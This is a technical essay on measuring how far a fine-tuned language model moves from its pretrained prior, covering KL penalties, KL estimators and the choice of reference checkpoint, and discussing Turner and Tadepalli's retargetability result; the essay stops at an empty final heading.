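# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model has moved from its pretrained prior

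## The pretrained prior, fine-tuning and retargetability

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers fine-tune a model to make it follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software. The fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the pretrained one. The training recipe alone is not enough to tell how much of the pretrained model's behavior remains, so researchers measure the change. They compare the probabilities that the two models assign to whole responses or to the next word, count the problems that each model can solve at least once in many attempts, subtract one set of weights from the other, or run the same behavioral tests on both.

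Interest in these measurements comes partly from the question of whether developers would have ended up with a model that behaves differently if they had rewarded something else. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a training process with this property retargetable and define the property exactly. Distance from the pretrained model is a less reliable guide to retargetability than it may seem, even though a model that has barely moved seems to owe its behavior more to pretraining than to the reward.

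### Tokens, responses and the prior

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, such a model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these next-token probabilities:

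$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token in position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has probability 0.04, and the product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. In one set of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.3, the whole continuation would have a probability of about three in ten trillion. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −29 for the 24-token example).

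A language model can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The pretrained prior is the policy that pretraining produces, before any fine-tuning. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a belief held before seeing the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the term in this literal sense, treating the reward in fine-tuning as evidence that updates the pretrained model.

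### What fine-tuning does to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each next token in them. OpenAI used SFT as the first step in building InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company employed about 40 contractors, whose work included writing example responses, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.

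Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on responses it has sampled itself. Each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations and trained the reward model on their picks. They used 5,000 such comparisons to tune a model for vivid physical description, and labelers preferred the tuned model to the original 86 percent of the time.

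In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the reward model. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with known integer answers. A response received +1 if its final answer matched and −1 otherwise. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and training raised the probability of responses whose reward was above the group's average and lowered the probability of those below it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students, rose from near zero to 50 percent.

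SFT can push the model toward text it would never have written, while RL can only reweight what the model samples.

### The KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues point out that if an RL run optimized only for reward, the best policy would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on a few tied ones. They call this distribution collapse and stress that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would fix it. Collapse is a problem because a person who likes one poem best still wants a model that can write others.

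The usual remedy is to charge the policy for leaving a reference checkpoint, a saved model from which developers measure distance. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where *r* is the reward. The second expression is the sequence-level KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence): the average log ratio between the tuned model's probability for a response and the reference's, over responses that the tuned model wrote. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 8 nats, a target that Ziegler and colleagues set in some of their runs, a typical response is about 3,000 times as probable under the tuned model as under the reference. The coefficient β is a price: one more nat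 of distance is worth paying for only if it brings at least β more reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable, since that model learned from judgments on the original model's samples and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar text. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Later work has mostly stressed the second purpose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty as a guard against policies that exploit the reward model's errors.

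On the Bayesian reading, β sets how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that with a strong penalty, the update away from the pretrained model is modest. It adds, based on experiments by Gao and colleagues, that an explicit penalty often achieves little beyond what developers could get by stopping the run once it reaches a given KL.

The value of β doesn't reliably indicate the distance either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values. To make runs comparable, they built a controller that adjusted β by at most 2 percent per step until the KL settled near a chosen target.

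Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty altogether. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so restraining it makes no sense. Its reward also comes from a checker rather than a learned model, which removes much of the penalty's second purpose. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in dropping the penalty, and *Terminal-RSI* (2026) trains command-line agents without one. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi models as further cases. He also reports that when he and his co-workers measured the effect in their own agent recipe, TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

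The practice is far from uniform, though. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its objective, varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, provides evidence for keeping the penalty. Without it, the entropy of the policy (the spread of its next-token distribution) fell sharply, and scores on recorded steps became a poorer guide to success on live tasks, with a correlation of 0.63 over all checkpoints, against 0.76 with the penalty. Rewards in that work are only partly verifiable, so some of the original reason for the penalty still applies. I think the penalty helps where the reward is unreliable and hurts where a checker is exact, but none of these works varied the penalty and the reliability of the reward together.

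Even without the KL penalty, standard RL algorithms clip each round of updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move from the policy that generated the samples. This slows the policy's movement but does not limit the total distance. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 where the developers still logged the KL to the reference. It rose for a while and then fluctuated. In such runs the KL is only a measurement, because the objective does not penalize it.

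### Retargetability

In Turner and Tadepalli's opening example, Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can end the game at either a cherry or an apple. The set *A* contains only death, and the set *B* contains the two fruits. For any procedure that picks an outcome based on a parameter θ, such as a utility function over the three outcomes, $f(A\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the outcome is in *A*.

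A permutation φ of θ keeps the same numbers and reassigns them to different outcomes. The orbit of θ is the set of all versions that permutations can produce. If death has utility 10, one fruit 5 and the other 0, the orbit has six members:

| Death | First fruit | Second fruit | A utility maximizer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | first fruit |
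| 0 | 10 | 5 | first fruit |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | second fruit |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | second fruit |

The function *f* is simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is one permutation φ that flips every preference for *A*:

$$\exists\,\phi\;\;\forall\,\theta:\quad f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Swapping the values of death and the first fruit is enough to retarget the utility maximizer, because the fruit then has the highest value whenever death had it before.

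Turner and Tadepalli prove from this that in every orbit at least as many parameters favor *B* as favor *A*. The permutation φ maps each parameter that favors *A* to one in the same orbit that favors *B*, and it never maps two parameters to the same one. They also prove that if a procedure has *n* such permutations whose results never coincide, at least *n* times as many parameters favor *B* as favor *A*. Pac-Man has two such permutations, one for each fruit, and in the table four members of the orbit favor *B* and two favor *A*. Since Pac-Man has several outcomes open to him only while he is alive, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable decision-makers tend to keep their options open, which they equate with seeking power. The count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, but developers do not draw their rewards at random from an orbit, so getting from "most parameters" to "probably"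 needs a further argument.

Their example of a procedure without the property is the "stubborn" chooser, which picks death whatever the utilities are. No permutation moves it.

A chooser that ignores θ and picks among the three endings at random still counts as retargetable from death to fruit. It favors the fruits under every θ, so there is no preference for death to flip and the condition holds vacuously. A test of whether a reward steers a language model should therefore also require at least one reward under which training favors *A* and a permuted reward under which it favors *B*.

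Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability is a property of the training process. In fine-tuning, θ is the reward and the process is everything else, including the pretrained model, the prompts, the algorithm and the number of steps. Testing for retargetability would take at least two training runs, one with θ and one with φ·θ, and a comparison of the results. The five kinds of measurement compare finished models, usually one tuned model and one reference, and a single pair of this kind can't show whether the process is retargetable.

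The distance a model moves from its pretrained prior can be a poor guide to how retargetable its training process is. Suppose a pretrained model is evenly split between two responses, and training moves it entirely to whichever one the developers reward. It ends log 2, or 0.69 nats, from where it began. Suppose another model gives the first response a probability of 1 percent, and a defect in its training moves it entirely to that response, whatever the reward. It ends 4.6 nats from where it began. The second model moves much further, although its training process is not retargetable.

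### How a strong prior could resist the reward

A prior is strong on a given prompt if it puts nearly all of its probability on one kind of response. The simplest reason to expect RL to have trouble changing a strong prior is that RL learns from samples. Turner and Tadepalli note that in the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, reward from a place the agent never reaches cannot affect what it learns. Similarly, reward for a response that a language model never writes cannot affect what the model learns.

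The group-based algorithm in *DAPO* illustrates this. If all 16 responses to a problem earn the same reward, none is better than average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A response type with a prior probability of one in 10,000 will appear in about one group in 600, and until it appears, moving the reward onto it changes nothing.

Even after a rare token has turned up and earned reward, it rises slowly. *DAPO* gives the arithmetic for the usual clipping range of 0.2: in one round a token with probability 0.01 can reach about 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 the limit lies above 1 and so does not bind. At that rate the rare token needs more than twenty rounds to pass one half. (The *DAPO* recipe widens the upper limit for this reason.)

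A KL penalty adds to the model's resistance to change, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the reference policy reweighted by the reward. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore keeps zero probability. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) tests a compromise that weights the penalty at each step by the pretrained model's certainty, so the policy can explore more freely where that model is unsure. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems, but it doesn't help in the hardest case, where the pretrained model is confidently wrong and the penalty still pulls the policy toward the error.

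Developers' practice is consistent with this. When the *DeepSeek-V3.2* team wanted their model to reason while using tools, they first wrote prompts that made it do so occasionally, so that RL had examples to reinforce. They also kept a synthetic environment for training only if the model solved its task at least once in 100 attempts. SFT deals with the rarity of the desired text more directly, because the demonstrations supply that text.

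There is also a serious argument that the prior helps retargeting. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, because they explore more and so discover more outcomes that a reward could select. Pretraining gives a language model this kind of reach. A randomly initialized network would write gibberish in answer to a competition problem, so every response would earn −1 and the choice among mathematical rewards would make no difference. On this argument, the prior makes retargeting possible. This is compatible with the opposing argument, because a prior can help by giving many kinds of behavior some probability, but hinder if it nearly excludes the alternatives. The success in *DAPO* doesn't show which is true of Qwen2.5-32B, because *DAPO* trained the model toward correct answers and never permuted the reward.

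### Distance from which checkpoint?

The reference is often a model other than the pretrained prior. For their style tasks in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that they had first trained on a corpus of books and then sharpened by lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7. In the InstructGPT work, the KL penalty is computed from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how far SFT had already moved the model from GPT-3. OpenAI addressed that movement separately, by mixing some pretraining updates into the RL stage after performance on public language benchmarks had dropped.

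Other reference policies change during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes its baseline for moving away from the snapshot that generated the latest samples, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's own weights as the anchor. A small KL to such an anchor means that the policy has changed slowly in recent steps, though it may still have moved far from its starting point.

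Strictly, a "base model" is a pretrained model without fine-tuning, but many papers use the term for whatever checkpoint their own run began with. A common example is R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on responses from its reasoning model R1. *Euston* (2026), on training a model not to go along with false mathematical claims, likewise lists DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as its "base model". The KL coefficient in that study was only 0.001, so the policy was free to move, but its distance from the starting checkpoint leaves out any change made by earlier training. A finding that RL "barely changed the base model" therefore shows that the model stayed close to its pretrained prior only if the base was a pretrained model, and not if it had already learned to reason by imitation.

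One might hope to repair this by adding up the stages: pretrained to SFT, then SFT to RL. The sum is wrong, because KL is not a true distance, as Lambert remarks. Let $\pi_0$ be the pretrained model, $\pi_1$ the model after SFT and $\pi_2$ the model after RL. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_2}\left[\log\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The last term resembles the KL of the first stage, but it averages over the final model's responses instead of the SFT model's, so it can be negative.

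Summing the KL divergences of successive training stages can badly misstate a model's distance from its pretrained prior, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose the pretrained model gives the responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and SFT changes both to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. If RL then changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the final model is 0.37 nats from the SFT model. The stages sum to 0.88 nats, but the final model is 1.76 nats from the pretrained one. If RL instead restored the original 0.9 and 0.1, the two stages would have the same KL values as before, but the final distance from the pretrained model would be zero.

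Current pipelines have many such stages. DeepSeek trained specialist models with RL, used them to write training data for DeepSeek-V3.2, and then ran thousands of further RL steps on the result. The model in *GLM-5* (2026) went through SFT and several rounds of RL. Its developers then trained it to match checkpoints from the earlier stages, to recover skills that later rounds had eroded. Measuring how far such a model has moved from its pretrained prior requires comparing it directly with the pretrained checkpoint, which outsiders can do only if the developer has released that checkpoint.

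## KL divergence over whole responses

The sequence-level KL that serves as a penalty in RL can also measure the distance between any two checkpoints. Written as a sum over every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sum is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. Each prompt has its own value, and researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts.

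Nobody can evaluate this sum directly for a neural language model because it has too many terms. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{113}$ different continuations of 24 tokens, and most responses are much longer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the set of possible strings is infinite. They know of efficient exact methods only for very special cases, such as deterministic finite-state automata (simple machines that produce text by moving between a fixed number of states). But it is easy to compute the probability each model assigns to any one response, by running the model over the text once and multiplying the next-token probabilities. Practical methods therefore estimate the sum from a sample of the tuned model's responses.

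### From whole responses to single tokens

Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log ratio is a sum over them:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Now take the average over the tuned model's responses, one position at a time. Hold the tokens before position *t* fixed. The tuned model draws $y_t$ from its own next-token distribution, so the average log ratio over that draw is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule for KL:

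$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Responses differ in length, so the sum needs a rule for where to stop. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the standard rule that once a response contains the end-of-text token, both models can only repeat that token, so the remaining positions add nothing to the sum. Ending the response is a token choice too, so a tuned model that differs from the reference only in stopping earlier still has a positive KL.

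The split is exact, and it shows that the sequence-level KL gives little weight to differences that follow an opening the tuned model rarely uses. Suppose the reference opens its replies with "Yes" and "No" equally often, and the tuned model opens with "Yes" 90 percent of the time and "No" otherwise. The first token contributes 0.37 nats. If the models agree on everything after "Yes" but differ by 2 nats after "No", the continuations add only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 nats, for a total of 0.57. The per-token terms are also very unequal in practice, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds the largest ones at the very start of a response.

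### Three estimators

The plain estimator samples *M* responses from the tuned model and averages their log ratios. Lambert implements it in a few lines of code that generate a response, score its tokens under both models, sum each set of log probabilities and subtract. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true KL, and its variance is proportional to 1/*M*.

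This estimate is noisy. A single log ratio is negative whenever the tuned model produces a response that is more likely under the reference model, so with few samples the estimate may be negative even though the true KL divergence can't be. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the log ratio is a sum over tokens and that its variance grows with the length of the response.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed an estimator that never goes below zero. Let *r* be the reference's probability for the sampled response divided by the tuned model's. The plain estimator is the average of −log *r*. Schulman adds a control variate, a quantity whose mean is known in advance and whose random errors tend to offset those of the original estimator. The quantity *r* − 1 qualifies, because its mean under the tuned model is zero:

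$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=1$$

So the mean of −log *r* + λ(*r* − 1) equals the KL divergence for any λ. The λ that minimizes the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to work out, so Schulman sets λ = 1, which gives *r* − 1 − log *r*. This is never negative for any sample, because log *r* never exceeds *r* − 1.

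Schulman tested this on two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value with the plain estimator and 1.42 times with his. Getting within about 10 percent of the true value would therefore take about 40,000 samples with the plain estimator but only about 200 with his. The advantage was much smaller at a true KL of 0.5, where the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value.

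Amini and colleagues use the chain rule instead. At every position of a sampled response, their Rao-Blackwellized estimator computes the full KL between the two next-token distributions, while the plain estimator uses only the log ratio of the sampled token. (Rao-Blackwellization is a general statistical technique that replaces a noisy quantity with its exact average, given part of the sample.) Amini and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never larger than the plain estimator's. Its estimates also can't be negative, because every term is a KL divergence.

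A single position with three possible tokens shows how the estimators differ. Suppose both models are about to fill in the adjective in a film review:

| Token drawn | Tuned probability | Reference probability | Plain | Schulman | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| poor | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| Average over draws | | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

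All three estimates have the same mean, but for a given prefix, the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is the same whichever token is sampled. Over a whole response, some noise remains because the prefixes are still random.

Summing over the whole vocabulary adds little computation, because both models already produce a probability for every token when they score a text. Amini and colleagues show that the sum leaves the order of the running time unchanged. Storing the full distributions can be inconvenient, and some training code keeps only part of them. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a version that keeps the sampling model's *K* most probable tokens and merges all others into a single category. The result is a lower bound on the full divergence, too low by exactly the probability of the merged category times the divergence inside it. *EMA Policy Gradient* removes this bias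 from the gradient of the penalty by adding one sampled token from the tail to the exact sum over the top tokens.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on two real models. The reference was a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, so the experiment does not measure distance from GPT-2's pretrained prior. They made the second model by tuning the reference toward positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. A sentiment classifier picked the better response in each pair.

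Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of one of 512 reviews from the evaluation set. The tuned model wrote 4,000 continuations of each prompt. The table gives the estimated KL in nats, averaged over prompts, and its standard deviation when the estimate uses one or ten continuations per prompt.

| Estimator | Mean | SD, one sample | SD, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
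| Schulman, λ = 1 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Schulman, λ tuned for low variance | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The standard deviations look small because each estimate averages over hundreds of prompts. If the prompts are independent, a standard deviation of 0.16 corresponds to about 3.6 nats for a single response, more than half of the KL. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs about half as many samples for the same precision.

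Schulman's estimator did much worse here than in his own test because some responses are likely under the reference but very unlikely under the tuned model. Suppose the reference writes some negative review with probability 1 percent and the tuned model writes it with probability one in a million. Then *r* is 10,000. In most sets of 4,000 samples the review never appears, and the estimate is too low by about 0.01 nats. It appears in about one set in 250, and that one sample raises the average by 2.5 nats. This review alone adds a standard deviation of about 10 nats to a one-sample estimate. When the review appears, it changes the plain estimate by only about 0.002 nats, since log *r* is only 9.2.

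Amini and colleagues observe the same pattern. The extreme ratios often came from negative reviews, and the problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts. They add that the variance of *r* may have no upper bound for some prompts.

They attribute the low mean of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing *r*, but responses missing from the samples may also explain it. The gap between 6.28 and 6.76 means that *r* averaged 0.52 in the samples, although its true mean is 1. This would happen if about half of the reference's probability lay on responses that the tuned model almost never wrote in 4,000 attempts. A gap between the two estimators can therefore be a useful sign that the tuned model has stopped producing much of what the reference produces.

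Amini and colleagues got the 2.54 by applying Schulman's formula to whole responses, so it shouldn't be read as the error of every training log that uses the formula. Training code usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. If *r* is 1.2 at each of 50 tokens, the whole-response ratio is about 9,100 and the whole-response formula gives roughly 9,100 nats, while the token-by-token version gives 0.9. Single tokens can still cause spikes in the token-by-token version, as "poor" does in the film-review example, but the ratios no longer multiply.

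RL needs the gradient of the KL, the direction in which to change the weights, and Shah and colleagues show that estimators with the right mean often give biased gradients. The plain estimator works if developers subtract it from the reward. If they put it directly into the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without holding the policy back. Some runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable in this setup. Schulman's estimator gives a biased gradient in either place. Training was stable when it was in the loss, where the popular GRPO algorithm puts it, but collapsed when it was in the reward.

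Readers can therefore infer little about the real strength of the penalty from a published KL coefficient unless they also know the estimator and where it enters. The estimator's noise also affects training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain gradient and 18 with the Rao-Blackwellized one, at penalties from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76 percent came from the Rao-Blackwellized group.

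### What changes the number

The sequence-level KL is the sum of the per-token divergences, but many people report the average per token. A 1,000-token response with 0.01 nats at each token has a sequence-level KL of 10 nats, which may be logged as either 10 or 0.01. The sum grows with length even if the models differ no more at each token. If the policy learns to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning at the same 0.01 nats per token, its sequence-level KL from the reference rises to 50 nats. The per-token average doesn't reflect this growth, while the sum combines it with any changes in what the model writes at each step.

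**Task prompts or neutral text.** KL divergence on the training prompts shows how far the model moved on the inputs it was trained on. To see whether it also moved on other prompts, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used a fixed set that they kept out of both training and task evaluation. They fine-tuned three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three tasks in a row, with 500 examples per task: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, so they could recover the reference model by switching the adapter off.

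On the fixed prompts, the arithmetic task consistently caused the largest rise in KL, and Gemma 3 1B was more sensitive than the Qwen and Llama models. Paula and colleagues also found harmful changes that task scores alone did not reveal. Their measure covers only the first token after each prompt, so it does not capture how the divergence adds up over a full answer. The reference models had also already been instruction-tuned.

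Some researchers instead score both models on text that neither wrote, such as encyclopedia articles. The plain average of log ratios then no longer estimates the KL between the models. If the text comes from a distribution *D*, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi)$$

which shows whether tuning made the model better or worse at predicting the text. It can be zero for two models that differ greatly. Schulman's formula doesn't solve the problem. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for one implementation, the result on tokens from another source is still a non-negative divergence, but it estimates neither of the two KLs. The better choice on neutral text is the full next-token KL at each prefix. It shows how differently the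 models would continue the text from there, and it doesn't depend on which token the author wrote next.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three RLVR models with their base models on problems from the 2024 AIME. The distribution of KL values was nearly the same whether the base model or the tuned model had written the text. The signed log-probability differences did depend on which model wrote the text, with a tail of positive values on the tuned model's text and a tail of negative values on the base model's. These are per-token values from mathematics, and the result could differ for a tuned model that no longer writes certain kinds of text at all.

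Many people sample with top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach *p*. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* used *p* = 0.7. In the film-review example, this setting leaves only "good". If a researcher samples that way but scores with the full distributions, the plain estimator always gives 0.56 and Schulman's always gives 0.13, although the true KL at that position is 0.25. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator still gives 0.25, but truncation affects which prefixes are sampled later.

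Collecting more samples does not fix this. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes the same mismatch in a related quantity, an average over the reference's responses that the paper's algorithm requires. The error has two parts, and more samples reduce only the part caused by limited sampling. The distance of the truncated policy itself may also be useful, since top-p sampling draws from that policy. In the example, the truncated policy always writes "good", and its KL from the full reference is 0.92 nats.

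RL systems often use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the gradients. Even with identical weights, small numerical differences lead the two programs to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so the tokens are sampled from a slightly different distribution than the one being scored.

A simple check is to compare an untouched model with itself, using log probabilities from the sampling program and from the scoring program. Any KL between the two comes from the software. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token would be easy to overlook, but it adds up to 10 nats over a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens. When outputs change after a speed-up of the sampling program, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) similarly recommends first checking the KL from a run in the standard 16-bit number format.

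The mismatch between training and sampling software has become a practical concern for long tasks with tools. Lambert describes terminal-agent work in which training became less stable when episodes went beyond ten assistant turns, a problem that didn't occur below five. He lists the mismatch as one cause, along with long episodes and data from slightly outdated policies. He says developers of such agents now worry more about drift from the sampling distribution than from the initial model.

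### The direction of KL

KL is not symmetric. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over what the tuned model writes, and KL(π_ref‖π) averages over what the reference writes. Suppose the reference refuses a request 1 percent of the time and the tuned model never does. In the first direction the cost is

$$1\times\log\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.01\ \text{nats}$$

because the remaining responses each became only slightly more likely. In the other direction the sum contains the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite.

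Language models seldom give any response a probability of exactly zero, so real values are usually finite, but the asymmetry remains. If the tuned model still refuses once in a million times, KL(π‖π_ref) is again 0.01 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.08. When tuning adds a behavior, KL(π‖π_ref) is the larger of the two. If the reference refuses once in a million times and the tuned model refuses 1 percent of the time, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.08 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.01. KL(π‖π_ref) also has no upper limit. *To Reason or to Fabricate* rejects it as a quantity to maximize partly because a policy could drive it toward infinity by writing text that is nearly impossible under the comparison model.

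The standard direction is thus sensitive to responses the tuned model has started giving, but changes little when the model stops giving rare ones. This matters for retargeting because a later run could hardly reinforce a rare type of response that an earlier run had nearly eliminated, and the earlier run's sequence-level KL would barely reflect the loss.

One can measure the other direction by sampling from the reference and averaging the reversed log ratios. Schulman also gives a formula that needs only the tuned model's samples, *r* log *r* − (*r* − 1). It depends heavily on the same rare samples with huge ratios that make his main estimator unreliable, so it works worst when the tuned model has dropped a behavior, which is when it would be most useful.

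Papers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. Shah and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, as do most papers on RL penalties, but *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* calls it the forward KL. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide than the name, particularly when comparing results. For instance, according to Lambert, the finding that KL predicts forgetting concerns the direction that averages over the original model.

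### How large is a nat?

Best-of-*n* sampling helps interpret KL values. It draws *n* responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the best. It involves no training, but the kept responses follow a new distribution, which has its own KL from the reference.

To compute it, rank all possible responses to a prompt by score and let *u* be a response's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. A response at rank *u* wins if all *n* − 1 others fall below it, so selection multiplies its probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. The log ratio is therefore ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. The average of ln *u* among the winners is −1/*n*, which gives

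$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The calculation assumes that no single response has a noticeable share of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound even without this assumption. The true value can be much lower. For example, if the reference has only two responses to a prompt and gives each a probability of one half, best-of-*n* cannot move further than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

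Picking the better of two samples gives a distribution at most 0.19 nats from the reference. For the best of 16 the limit is 1.8 nats, for the best of 1,000 it is 5.9, and for the best of 10,000 it is 8.2. Beyond the first few samples, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The 6.76 nats in the GPT-2 experiment correspond to the best of at least 2,300 samples, and the 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 to the best of at least 8,100. By this standard, a divergence of a few nats represents a lot of selection. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies the same bound to image generators and compares RL with picking the best of several images from the model before RL.

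The comparison works poorly for long responses because a tuned model's KL accumulates with length, while the upper bound on the KL of best-of-*n* does not depend on length. The same total KL can come from a drastic change in one decision or mild changes in hundreds. For example, a shift of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens equals the KL of selecting the best of about 60,000 responses, but it may reflect only a slight change in wording throughout.

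### Values from recent RL runs

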